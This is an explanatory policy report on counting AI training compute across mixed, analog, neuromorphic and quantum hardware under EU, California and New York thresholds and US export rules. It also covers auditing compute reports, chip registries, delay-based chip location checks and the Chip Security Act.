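A rule for quantum computers needs to consider both the number of qubits and the error rate, because a machine with many unreliable qubits may be able to do less than a smaller, more accurate one. A program that uses 500 gates has a 0.7% chance of running without an error if each gate fails once in a hundred times, and a 61% chance if each fails once in a thousand times.

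These criteria describe a machine's ability to run quantum programs, so they don't measure how useful it is for training AI. The GPUs that prepare the quantum machine's problems and correct its errors still fall under 3A090 if they meet its thresholds. An exporter of a hybrid quantum system has to classify the QPU and the conventional chips separately, because there is no combined total for the whole system.

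### Choosing a measure

A regulator could base a new definition on peak speed, memory bandwidth, performance on set tasks, a list of named products or the capacity of a whole system. These options differ in cost and in what they cover.

| Measure | What the regulator needs | Hardware it misses | Hardware it wrongly includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | A datasheet | Chips with slow arithmetic and fast memory; analog chips, unless the rule converts their operations | CPUs with matrix units |
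| Memory bandwidth | A datasheet and a decision about which memory counts | SRAM chips, if only DRAM counts | Ordinary processors, if all SRAM counts |
| Performance on set tasks | A laboratory, test models and working software | Chips that cannot yet run the test, or whose software improves later | Few, if the tasks are well chosen |
| Named products | Staff who follow new releases | Anything released since the last update | Old products that nobody removes |
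| Whole system | Knowledge of where the chips will go | Chips sold separately, before anyone connects them | Large systems for weather forecasting and other science |

Testing chips on real tasks is the fairest way to compare unlike hardware. A regulator can run the same language model on a GPU and on a chip that computes with light, without having to decide what counts as an operation. Training tests would also reveal weaknesses that peak speed does not show, such as the limited memory that slowed chip D in Shanghai.

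A chip's measured speed depends heavily on how the laboratory sets up the test. In IBM's comparison, the H100 produced about eight times as many tokens a second with 16 requests at once as with one. A regulator would have to specify the model, the precision, the number of users and the maximum delay, then repeat the test as software improved. Manufacturers might also tune their products to do badly on the test.

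Laboratories could run a standard model for the 100 or so extra licence applications that the Bureau expects each year under the January 2026 rule, but no regulator could do so for tens of millions of items. The rule already requires an independent American laboratory to check the claimed specifications of every shipment, usually by testing a sample.

Named lists are quick to write and make it clear to exporters which chips are covered. They work best as a temporary measure when a new product reveals a gap in the general definition. The H20 requirement was more durable than a simple list because it also covered chips with similar bandwidth. Regulators cannot easily keep a list current when companies design chips for their own use, since they may not learn of a new model until it is already running.

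A rule that measures whole systems can cover large numbers of small chips. A chip with a TPP of 1,500 is below the lowest threshold in 3A090, but a hundred of them have a combined TPP of 150,000, more than nine H100s. Adjusted peak performance already combines the speeds of several chips in one computer, and the November 2026 rule adds up TPP across data centres. That rule covers 3A090 chips but not separately sold HBM (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Its total therefore includes only chips that already meet the single-chip definition, so a data centre full of smaller chips would not count.

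Peak speed remains the best first test for digital chips because anyone can check it before a sale. Adding memory bandwidth to the definition would cover inference chips like the H20 directly. Analog and photonic chips need their own conversion rule, and a laboratory could test the few products that still fall near a boundary.

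## Counting the compute of a training run on mixed hardware

A training-compute threshold applies to a model, whereas export rules classify a chip by what it could do. The developer therefore has to add up all the operations used to train the model, whichever chips performed them.

In the EU, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, unless the developer convinces the European Commission that it is not among the most advanced. The copy of the AI Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu still had this figure in September 2026, after that summer's amendments.

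California's threshold is ten times as high. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition and takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version of the RAISE Act also required that the compute cost more than $100 million, but it separately covered any model that learned from a frontier model's output. Legislators removed both provisions, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), so coverage now depends more on the number of operations.

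| Law | Threshold | Integer operations | Generated training data | Later fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ floating-point operations | Not on a literal reading | Counts, unless the data is public | Counts |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | Count | Not mentioned | Counts, as does reinforcement learning |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | Count | Not mentioned | Counts, as does reinforcement learning |

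The EU entry for integers follows from the AI Act, which defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers" (reproduced in Law Insider's *floating-point operation definition*). Multiplying two integers does not fit this definition. The definition is also oddly broad, because "assignment" means storing a number, so copying a weight would count. The Commission's formulas, however, count only arithmetic.

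### What belongs in the total

The general rule in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) is that developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

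The count includes the operations used to generate training text, even if the developer did not publish that text. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the operations for all 100. If it builds a model by merging the weights of several others, it must count the training of each. This also applies when distant sites each train their own copy of a model and the developer combines the copies. If two sites each perform 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the combined model's total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, which exceeds the threshold even though neither site reached it alone.

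Developers may leave out several other uses of compute:

- generating data that anyone can access, because it may be indistinguishable from other public data
- testing the finished model, including attempts to make it misbehave
- experiments that helped only by teaching the staff something
- training a larger "parent" model whose output the new model learned from
- training a separate model that scores the new model's answers
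- repeating a calculation to save memory.

The exclusion for parent models covers the compute used to train them but not the compute they use to generate text. Suppose a parent model with 500 billion weights took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train and then generated a trillion unpublished tokens for training a smaller model. The smaller model's developer leaves out the 5 × 10²⁵ operations but counts the 10²⁴ used to generate the tokens, at two operations per weight per token.

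The guidelines do not discuss the attempts that a model makes during reinforcement learning. These are unpublished data that the developer generates for training, so they should count, even if the developer discards them. They probably also count under California's law, which includes reinforcement learning, because sampling is part of that stage. Text that a developer generates before pre-training is harder to place under that law because it belongs to none of the listed stages.

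The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. For this lower threshold, developers count only the operations that directly helped to update the model's weights, so the compute used to generate data counts towards 10²⁵ but not towards 10²³.

### Two ways to count

Developers can use any method that they believe is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, provided they document their assumptions. The Commission describes two. The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

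*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

*N* is the number of chips, *L* is how long they ran in seconds, *H* is each chip's peak speed in FLOP/s, and *U* is their utilisation, the average share of that peak they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia A100s. With a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the training compute is 200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5, or about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

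The architecture-based method ignores the chips. The developer works out how many operations the model needs to process an example and correct its weights, then multiplies by the number of times this happened. For an ordinary language model that uses all its weights for every token, there is a shortcut:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*P* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. A model with 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion tokens took about 7.5 × 10²² operations.

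This shortcut suits pre-training on mixed hardware. The Shanghai researchers trained one model on four kinds of chip, each with its own peak speed and utilisation, but the count of six operations per weight per token applies to all of them. The shortcut works less well with long documents because it omits most of the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. In a model whose layers are 8,192 numbers wide, the missing work adds about 4% for a 4,096-token text and about 130% for a 131,072-token text. The Commission tells developers to use the shortcut only if the number of weights is much larger than a twelfth of the text's length in tokens. Any large model meets this condition, so it does little to prevent undercounting. Comparing the text's length with the width of the layers would be more useful.

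### A 60-day run on two groups of chips

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion weights for 60 days, or 5.184 million seconds. One group of chips does the training while another generates unpublished samples for the model to learn from.

| Group | Chips | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | Utilisation | Operations in 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 4,000 | 10¹⁵ | 40% | 8.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Generating samples | 8,000 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 10% | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
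| Total | 12,000 | | | 1.04 × 10²⁵ |

The model exceeds the EU threshold only because the compute used to generate the samples counts. If the generated text were public, the total would be 8.3 × 10²⁴ operations and the presumption would not apply. In California and New York, the run is at about a tenth of the threshold with or without the samples. With ten times as many chips, training would take 8.3 × 10²⁵ operations and the samples 2.1 × 10²⁵. The run would then cross those states' threshold only if the samples counted, and neither state's law specifies how to treat generated data.

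The architecture-based method provides a check. Training on 13.8 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.38 × 10¹³ operations, or 8.3 × 10²⁴. Generating 10.4 trillion tokens takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 1.04 × 10¹³ operations, or 2.1 × 10²⁴. If the developer logged roughly these numbers of tokens, the two methods agree.

Averaging the two groups can give a developer the wrong total. The Commission tells developers with different kinds of chip to average the peak speeds, weighted by the number of chips of each kind, which gives 6.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s here. If the developer averages utilisation in the same way, it gets 20%, and the formula gives 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fifth too low. The slow, poorly used chips have too much influence on the average because there are so many of them. Weighting utilisation by each group's total peak speed gives 25% and the correct total. Calculating each group separately and adding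 the results is simpler and safer.

The reported total of 1.04 × 10²⁵ is only 4% above the threshold, while the permitted error is 30% either way, so the true total could be anywhere from 7.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.35 × 10²⁵. If the training chips averaged 38% utilisation instead of 40%, the total would fall just below the threshold. Developers must also round the total to two significant figures. This run would be reported as 1.0 × 10²⁵, which looks equal to the threshold, although the law requires a model to exceed it.

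Repeating calculations to save memory could also change the result. If the training chips repeat the whole forward calculation, they perform eight operations per weight per token instead of six. A quarter of the operations counted in a measured utilisation of 40% would then be repeats. The guidelines allow developers to leave these out but don't require it, and doing so would lower the total to 8.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Two developers with identical runs could therefore report figures on opposite sides of the threshold.

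The developer should estimate the total compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. Otherwise, it must keep tracking the total, especially when a second group of chips joins later. The run in the example would pass the threshold on its 58th day.

### Low precision, integers and zeros

The Commission counts every floating-point operation equally, whatever its precision. The export measure, TPP, instead gives a 16-bit operation four times the weight of a 4-bit one. The advantage of equal counting is that a model's total does not depend on the number format. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 13.8 trillion tokens counts as 8.3 × 10²⁴ operations at any precision. But a 4-bit operation uses up as much of the threshold as a 16-bit one, even though it does less.

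Precision still affects the hardware-based method, because a chip has a different peak for each format. Ironwood's 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak, so a developer that measures utilisation against the 16-bit peak but multiplies by the 8-bit peak gets twice the correct result. A run that uses both formats needs a separate calculation for each.

A literal reading of the EU AI Act excludes integer operations. IBM's NorthPole generates text with 4-bit integers, and if the 8,000 sample-generating chips in the example did the same, that reading would exclude nearly all their operations. The guidelines' instruction to count "all operations" equally suggests a broader intention, but the rest of the sentence refers only to floating-point precision. California's wording covers integer operations too. An auditor can count them as easily as floating-point ones, so there is no practical reason to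 exclude them.

Some chips skip operations on weights that are zero. If half of a model's weights are zero throughout training, chips that skip them all perform about half the operations that the shortcut predicts. The guidelines have no rule on whether to count the skipped operations. Counting only the operations performed fits the legal definition better, but an auditor would need copies of the model saved at several stages, since which weights are zero can change during training.

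A related problem affects mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Counting all the weights gives 9 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the EU threshold, but the correct figure counts only the weights in use and is 4.5 × 10²⁴, less than half the threshold. The Commission recommends the shortcut only for models that use every weight for each token.

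### Analog currents, spikes and qubits

An analog grid does the equivalent of two digital operations per weight each time it processes a set of inputs. If the designer splits each weight between two grids for precision, the two parts should count as one weight, because a digital chip would do the same job with one multiplication. An auditor who knows the model's size and the number of tokens can check the total without measuring currents. The same method works for photonic processors.

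The EU definition is less helpful here because it counts floating-point operations, while analog and optical hardware computes with currents and light. In the training system that Wu and colleagues simulated, analog grids do two-thirds of the operations. If a run on that system were equivalent to 1.2 × 10²⁵ digital operations, digital chips would perform only about 4 × 10²⁴ of them, so a literal count would put the run well below the threshold. No one has yet trained a large model this way, which gives the Commission time to define an equivalent for operations that are not digital.

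Operations on a spiking chip can be counted in several ways. A neuron that receives spikes from 50 of its 1,000 inputs performs 50 additions, while a conventional neuron of that size performs 2,000 operations, so the two counts differ by a factor of 40. If the chip handles each input over ten time steps, with 50 spikes at each step, the neuron performs 500 additions and the factor falls to four. The number of additions also depends on the data, so an auditor needs either the chip's record of spikes or a rerun on the same inputs.

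Kashif and colleagues report that makers of these chips used to publish results in incompatible units, such as spikes per neuron or joules per answer. NeuroBench, a set of standard tests that a group of companies and universities proposed in 2023, makes comparisons easier. But its main measures, such as delay and energy per sample, describe how well a system performs a task rather than how many operations its training used.

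Quantum gates have no useful equivalent in conventional operations. If each gate counts as one operation, a processor that performs a million gates a second for a year performs only about 3 × 10¹³ operations. An official could instead count the operations that a conventional computer would need to simulate the circuit. The most direct simulation stores 2ⁿ numbers for *n* qubits and updates them all at every gate. At one operation per number, a single gate on 84 qubits would exceed the EU threshold, whether or not it helped to train anything. Many circuits can also be simulated faster, so the count would change whenever someone found a better method. Until quantum processors contribute to training, it makes more sense to count the work of the conventional chips and record the number of qubits, gates and runs separately.

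| Operation | Is there an equivalent digital count? | Who could check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Low-precision floating point | Yes, one for one | Anyone who knows the number of weights and tokens |
| Integer | Yes, one for one, but a literal reading of the EU definition excludes it | Anyone who knows the number of weights and tokens |
| Skipped zeros | Two counts: operations performed, or operations without skipping | An auditor with saved copies of the model |
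| Analog or photonic multiply-accumulate | Yes, two operations per weight per use | An auditor who knows the model's layout and the number of inputs |
| Spike | Several, with no agreed choice | The operator, or an auditor with spike records |
| Quantum gate | No | The operator can record gates, but nobody can convert them reliably |

### Do thresholds apply to neuromorphic chips?

Kashif and colleagues argue that compute thresholds don't work at all for neuromorphic hardware. Regulators use the number of operations as a stand-in for capability. A neuromorphic chip computes only when spikes arrive, so it may perform a task with very few operations, and a capable system could stay far below any threshold. Some of these chips also keep changing their weights while in use, so training never ends and there is no final total to report.

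Their main evidence for the first part of the argument is IBM's NorthPole test. They estimate from "synaptic events" that NorthPole needed about a hundredth as many operations as an H100. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the test, because both chips ran the same model and NorthPole has no spikes to count.

The ordinary method also works for the model's training, which IBM did without using NorthPole. Three billion weights and a trillion tokens give 1.8 × 10²² operations. Adapting the model to 4-bit numbers took another 8.5 billion tokens, which adds less than 1%. The total is about 1/550 of the EU threshold. NorthPole shows that a specialised chip can run a small model on little electricity, but it is not a case of a powerful model whose training compute went uncounted.

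To support their claim about thresholds, Kashif and colleagues would need a neuromorphic system that learned to do what large models do with far fewer training operations. They would have to count every operation in its training, including any run on GPUs, because developers often train a conventional network first and then convert it to a spiking one. They would also need to compare the system with conventional models on a wide range of tasks and at several sizes, to see whether the saving lasts as models grow. If a spiking system matched a 10²⁵-operation model after only 10²³ operations, the present threshold would not cover it. Even then, a lower threshold for spiking systems might be a better response than abandoning the count.

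The NorthPole result is a stronger objection to the AI Act's use of energy to estimate compute. The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if its training compute falls below 10²⁵ FLOP. Annex XIII, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows it to estimate that compute from the cost, time and energy of training. This helps with hardware that has no agreed FLOP count, but energy would understate the work done by a very efficient chip. The Commission should therefore give more weight to the annex's other criteria, such as the number of weights and the amount of data.

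The argument about continuous learning is better, because present rules assume that a developer can state a total for training compute, and a device that learns every day keeps adding to it. A device that performs a trillion operations a second continuously would reach about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations in a year, roughly a 300,000th of the EU threshold. But if a million such devices combined what they learned into one model, the total would be about 3 × 10²⁵, three times the threshold. A regulator should therefore ask whether the devices share what they learn.

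Kashif and colleagues suggest two other measures. The first is the energy a chip uses to produce an answer on a standard test. This depends more on the chip and its settings than on the model, as the H100's varying results in IBM's comparison showed, so it cannot replace a training threshold.

The other measure, the "weight-change ratio", is more promising. Many neuromorphic chips can signal whenever they change a weight, and the ratio is the number of weights that changed in a given period divided by the total. If 2,000 out of a million weights changed, the ratio is 0.2%. A low, steady ratio means the model is mostly fixed, and a sudden rise could indicate new learning or tampering. An inspector could use the ratio to decide when a model needs to be tested again, but it would not measure how much compute the learning took, because a weight that changed a thousand times counts once.

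### Errors an auditor can find

An auditor can often find mistakes in a compute report by working out the utilisation it implies. In the 60-day run, the training chips could have performed at most 2.07 × 10²⁵ operations. The estimate from the token count is 8.3 × 10²⁴, so the chips must have achieved 40% of their peak. This is believable, and the Commission assumes 50% in its own examples.

If the developer used peak speed instead of achieved speed for both groups, it would report 4.1 × 10²⁵, four times the true total. That figure implies 100% utilisation, which no large training run achieves. A similar error is harder to notice when monitoring software reports "utilisation" as the share of time a chip was busy. A chip that generates text for one user may be busy all day while using less than 1% of its arithmetic capacity. An auditor should ask how the developer measured utilisation, especially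 for chips that generate samples.

The peak speed used in the calculation may be wrong. The Commission's example for the H100 uses 989 trillion FLOP/s and reaches 6.5 × 10²³ operations for 370,000 chip-hours. A developer who used a brochure figure that assumes the chip skips half the weights would get twice that total. The auditor can check which number format the training logs show and look up the chip's peak for that format without skipping.

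Double counting is a particular risk when different groups of chips share a model. Suppose the 4,000 training chips form four groups, each holding a quarter of the layers. If the developer counts the whole model's operations for every group, the sum is 3.3 × 10²⁵, which is more than the chips could have performed at full speed. The developer can get the correct total by counting only the layers each group holds, or by counting the whole model once. Developers can also double the total by converting multiply-accumulates into operations when the manufacturer has already done so.

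If a report omits stages of the run, its total will be too low, though the remaining figures may still look consistent. An auditor can find omissions by comparing the report with the number of hours the developer used each chip. The run in the example took 17.3 million chip-hours, but a report that covered only training would account for 5.8 million. The developer would have to explain the other 11.5 million. Some might have gone to customers or to research that the Commission excludes, so the gap would not prove that the report is wrong.

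Generating samples that are later discarded is the easiest stage to miss, because the developer may have deleted them. An estimate based on the tokens in the final training data would then be too low, and the auditor would have to rely on chip-hours or on logs kept at the time. Cloud companies already record the type of chip and the hours for billing, as Ansari notes, but each company has records only for its own customers, and a developer that owns its chips has no such bill. By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the state's definition of a frontier model. It must consider this problem, because one of its criteria is whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

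## Tracing chips from factory to data centre

An auditor checking a developer's compute report needs to know how many chips the developer has and where they are. Companies along the supply chain already hold most of this information, but each records only its own part, in its own units. A foundry counts wafers, a packager counts finished chips and a data-centre operator counts servers. A chip registry would connect these records by giving each chip a serial number and noting its owner and location whenever they change.

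| Stage | Existing record | Who holds it | What a registry would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Design files and claimed performance | Designer | Model, memory, and peak speed in each number format |
| Fabrication | Wafers finished, process used, size of each piece of silicon (die) | Foundry | Number of dies made for each design |
| Packaging | Dies received, test results, scrap | Foundry or packager | A serial number for each working chip, and the number scrapped |
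| Memory | Stacks delivered to each packager | Memory maker | Number of stacks in each chip model |
| Server assembly | Parts list | Server maker | Serial numbers of the chips in each server |
| Sale | Invoice and export papers | Seller | Buyer and its ultimate parent company |
| Installation | Asset list and monitoring logs | Operator | Site and date |
| Resale | Invoice | Both owners | A matching report from each |
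| Disposal | Certificate of destruction | Operator and recycler | Serial numbers destroyed |

Packaging is the best place to start a registry, because the packager tests each chip and is the first to know how many work. The memory makers' records provide an independent check of the packager's count. Nvidia's H100 has five stacks of HBM, so a packager that used 500,000 stacks on H100s should have made about 100,000 chips. This check doesn't work for chips like Groq's, which keep a model's weights in SRAM instead of HBM.

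US rules already produce some of these records. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the number shipped to US customers. An exporter that has shipped 200,000 units of a chip in the United States could send at most 100,000 to China and Macau, and needs a reliable count to prove it stayed within the limit.

The November 2026 rule added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States can receive chips in these countries without a licence if the exporter files monthly reports. According to the National Law Review, each report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. This covers most of what a registry entry would contain, but it does not include serial numbers, so an inspector could not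 tell whether the chips in a building were the ones reported.

### The presumption that an advanced chip is controlled

Foundries make chips to other companies' designs and often cannot tell how fast the finished product will be. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) explains that contracts may forbid a foundry to analyse the design files, and that performance is hard to judge from those files. A customer could also understate a chip's speed, or order dies that look harmless and have another company combine them in one package. An earlier warning sign was a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but some chips above the export thresholds did not fit that description.

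In January 2025 the Bureau therefore introduced a test based on things that manufacturers can check for themselves:

1. The foundry or packager checks how the chip was made. If it is a logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre process or a more advanced one, or has non-planar transistors, the Bureau presumes that it belongs in the upper tier of entry 3A090 and is meant for data centres.
2. If the designer is on the Bureau's "approved" list or meets the conditions to be "authorized", the presumption no longer applies.
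3. For other designers, a foundry can overcome the presumption by packaging the chip itself, outside China and certain other countries, and attesting that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. An approved packager can give the same attestation.
4. If the package contains no HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The Bureau's explanation gives no figure for 2028.

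The manufacturer estimates the number of transistors by multiplying the die's area by the transistor density its process allows. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a die of 280 square millimetres has 28 billion transistors, which is below the limit. Two such dies in one package have 56 billion and exceed it, so a customer cannot avoid the limit by splitting a processor into pieces and having an approved packager join them.

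The original approved list had 33 designers, including Nvidia, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Cerebras. Officials had vetted their compliance records. The Bureau also approved 24 packagers. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) notes that there is no equivalent list for foundries, although TSMC and several others are on the packager list.

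"Authorized" status is a temporary arrangement for other designers headquartered in Taiwan or certain partner countries, as long as their ultimate parent is not in China or another country under the strictest controls. Such a designer gives its foundry information about itself and its chips, and the foundry reports the products and quantities to the Bureau of Industry and Security every quarter. The Bureau's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the end of this arrangement from April to 31 December 2026. To stay authorized after that, a designer must have applied for approved status, and it keeps authorized status for only 180 days after applying while it waits for a decision. A company that applied on the last day would have until the end of June 2027.

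### How the rules treat a start-up

These tests can catch a chip that is too slow to be covered by 3A090. An inference chip that keeps its weights in SRAM usually needs six transistors per bit. Storing 640 megabytes therefore takes about 31 billion transistors, which is over the 30-billion limit even without any arithmetic units. If the chip's TPP is only 1,000, it falls well below both tiers of 3A090, but unless the designer is approved or authorized, the foundry cannot simply rely on the designer's word about the chip's speed.

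The November 2026 rule made this more serious by requiring a foundry or packager to get a licence to send an upper-tier chip anywhere in the world if the designer is neither approved nor authorized. The 2025 rule had relied on the AI Diffusion Rule for its worldwide reach, and the Bureau stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. According to the National Law Review, the new rule also bars designers from using the two transistor-count routes if they are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 or the five newly controlled countries. The country groups are the Bureau's lists of countries that raise particular security concerns.

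Holland & Knight highlights Israel, whose chip designers cannot become authorized because it is not an eligible partner country. Israel is also in Country Group D:4, which suggests that its designers cannot use the transistor-count routes either. If so, an Israeli start-up would need approved status, or its foundry would need a licence, even for a small chip. The original approved list included no company headquartered in Israel. Applicants don't need to have made a chip already, but officials consider their history of buying advanced chips and complying with export controls, and a new company has little of either.

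Holland & Knight expects "immediate" disruption for Israeli designers that lack approval. It made this forecast less than two weeks after the rule took effect and reported no cancelled orders.

Company structure can make a designer's status hard to determine. Globes' *New Herzliya-based co aims to shake up AI chip market* describes Axonica Labs, which plans a cheap, energy-efficient inference chip. Axonica combines an American company that has a research centre in Israel with a company registered in the United Kingdom. Its foundry would have to establish both where Axonica is located and where its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

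The Bureau has good reason to be strict, because a shell company can lie about a chip's speed. But the transistor test gives an honest start-up no way to prove that its chip is slow. The Bureau could let an independent laboratory measure the first working samples, as it already does for shipments to China, and exempt the design if they are slow enough.

### Chips that their designer never sells

The foundry reports leave out the largest custom-chip programmes. They cover only "authorized" designers, and Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are in a separate "approved" category. The Bureau reasons that approved companies are unlikely to let their chips be diverted. That makes sense for preventing smuggling, but it leaves the Bureau without a regular count of the chips these companies use to train and run their models. Analysts have to estimate the number of Google's TPUs from Broadcom's revenue,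 although the foundry and the packager already know it.

A company that sends its own chips abroad is exporting them even if nobody buys them. If Google installed its Ironwood chips in its own data centre in Singapore, the exporter would have to include them in the new monthly reports. If Google installed them in the United States instead, they would not appear in any of the reports described here.

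A registry that began at packaging instead of the first sale would include these chips. This would add little work, because few foundries can make such chips and they already file quarterly reports for other designers. Adding the approved designers to those reports would give officials a total for each model, but they would still have to ask the owner where it had installed the chips. Such a list would be commercially sensitive, so the Bureau would have to keep it confidential.

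### Older processes and photonic foundries

The foundry presumption covers logic chips with advanced or non-planar transistors, so it does not apply to a photonic or analog chip made on an older process with planar transistors. Counting transistors would also be of little use in assessing a photonic chip, since modulators and detectors perform much of its computation. But many designs place the optical part on top of a digital control chip, and the presumption would apply to that control chip if a foundry made it on an advanced process.

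New photonic factories may operate outside the supply chain that regulators know best. In June 2026 the Israel Innovation Authority (2026) and Israel's defence research directorate offered up to 150 million shekels to establish a photonics facility open to companies and researchers. The facility is to offer design, prototyping, testing and packaging, and to help companies move to volume manufacturing in Israel or elsewhere. The operator must set it up within 18 months and offer some services within a year.

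Such a facility could make only optical links or sensors, so its existence is weak evidence of a gap in AI controls. Working photonic processors are still so small that regulators do not yet need to register every photonic chip. They could ask photonic and memory factories to report only large orders for chips that perform matrix multiplication. This would cover optical processors and analog flash chips, whatever process the factory used, but not ordinary optical links.

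### Systems assembled from small parts

A server built entirely from chips below 3A090's thresholds is not covered, however fast the server is as a whole. For example, a server with eight chips of 1,500 TPP each would have about three-quarters of an H100's TPP.

The transistor test does not solve this problem, because it adds up the dies in one package but not the packages in a server. The server maker is the right company to report such systems, because it knows how many chips are connected and the packager may not. A registry could require an entry for any server whose chips have a combined TPP above 4,800, the level at which a single data-centre chip enters the upper tier. It would need to exempt ordinary processors with matrix units to avoid being flooded with entries for office and web servers.

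### Locating a chip by signal delay

A registry records where a chip should be. A location check tests whether it is there, using the fact that a signal cannot travel faster than light:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip replied, and measures the delay.
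4. It calculates how far away the chip could be.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore queries a chip and receives its reply 6 milliseconds later, the signal spent at most 3 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 600 kilometres. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 900 kilometres. That rules out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away, but the chip could still be in Malaysia or Indonesia.

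A longer delay is much weaker evidence of where a chip is. If a reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,000 kilometres away by fibre, but it could also be in Singapore behind a slow connection. Cables rarely run straight, which makes the chip seem farther away than it is, and every millisecond it takes to sign the number adds 100 kilometres to the estimate. Officials can use servers in several cities to narrow the area, but they should treat a slow reply as a reason to investigate, not as proof of smuggling.

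The chip needs a secret key that its owner cannot copy, a quick way to sign messages and a network connection. The registry must also record which key belongs to which serial number. Nvidia's H100 can already sign statements about itself, but the analog, photonic and spiking prototypes described earlier have no comparable feature. A server could sign on behalf of such chips, but the test would then locate the server, and someone would have to check that the chips were still inside it.

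Nvidia's public and private positions on tracking seem to have differed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), citing an MIT Technology Review report, says Nvidia representatives had privately told Congressman Bill Foster that the company could comply. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

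Nvidia's later actions support him. On 30 November it announced that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. The software does not help track an operator's TPUs or Trainium chips, so a registry for mixed hardware would have to combine several companies' tools.

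### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make some form of tracking compulsory. A committee voted 42 to 0 for a revised version (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. The last lawmaker whose approval they needed agreed on 3 December.

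At that point, Congress still had to pass the defence bill and the president had to sign it before the Act became law. Congress has passed such a bill every year for half a century. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an advocacy group put the chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass at up to 65%. That estimate was made on the day the final approval came, and the odds have probably improved since.

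The US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), the original text, covers chips classified under 3A090, computers under 4A090, and items in two related entries that meet the same thresholds. It also covers products that contain them. Eastland's sources said that the bill had changed little in the final negotiations, so the following chips would probably have this status:

| Hardware | Covered if sent abroad? |
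|---|---|
| H100, TPU Ironwood | Yes |
| H20 | No, because it falls below 3A090's thresholds |
| NorthPole | No, for the same reason |
| Purely analog or photonic chip | Probably not, because 3A090 requires a digital processing unit |
| Server built entirely from uncovered chips | No |
| HBM sold on its own | Yes on a literal reading, although a memory stack cannot report its location |
| Any chip that stays in the United States | No |

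Another proposed amendment to the defence bill, from the US House of Representatives (2026), also covers products that are "functionally equivalent" to controlled chips. That wording could include more unusual hardware, but exporters would find it harder to apply than a numerical threshold.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's March 2026 text, which allows software, firmware, hardware or physical security, including periodic audits at the buyer's site, so not every chip would have to respond to a signal. The Commerce Department would choose among these methods. It would have a year to require a basic mechanism for exported chips and to require companies to report when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted. Stronger mechanisms would be optional and might take about four years. If the Act became law in December 2026,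 the basic requirement might not apply until December 2027.

Rehman, who says she has no legal training, objects that an operator could move chips before a scheduled audit. She is right that "periodic" does not guarantee surprise visits, though the Department could order them. Having a choice of mechanisms helps with mixed hardware, because an inspector can count chips that cannot sign a message.

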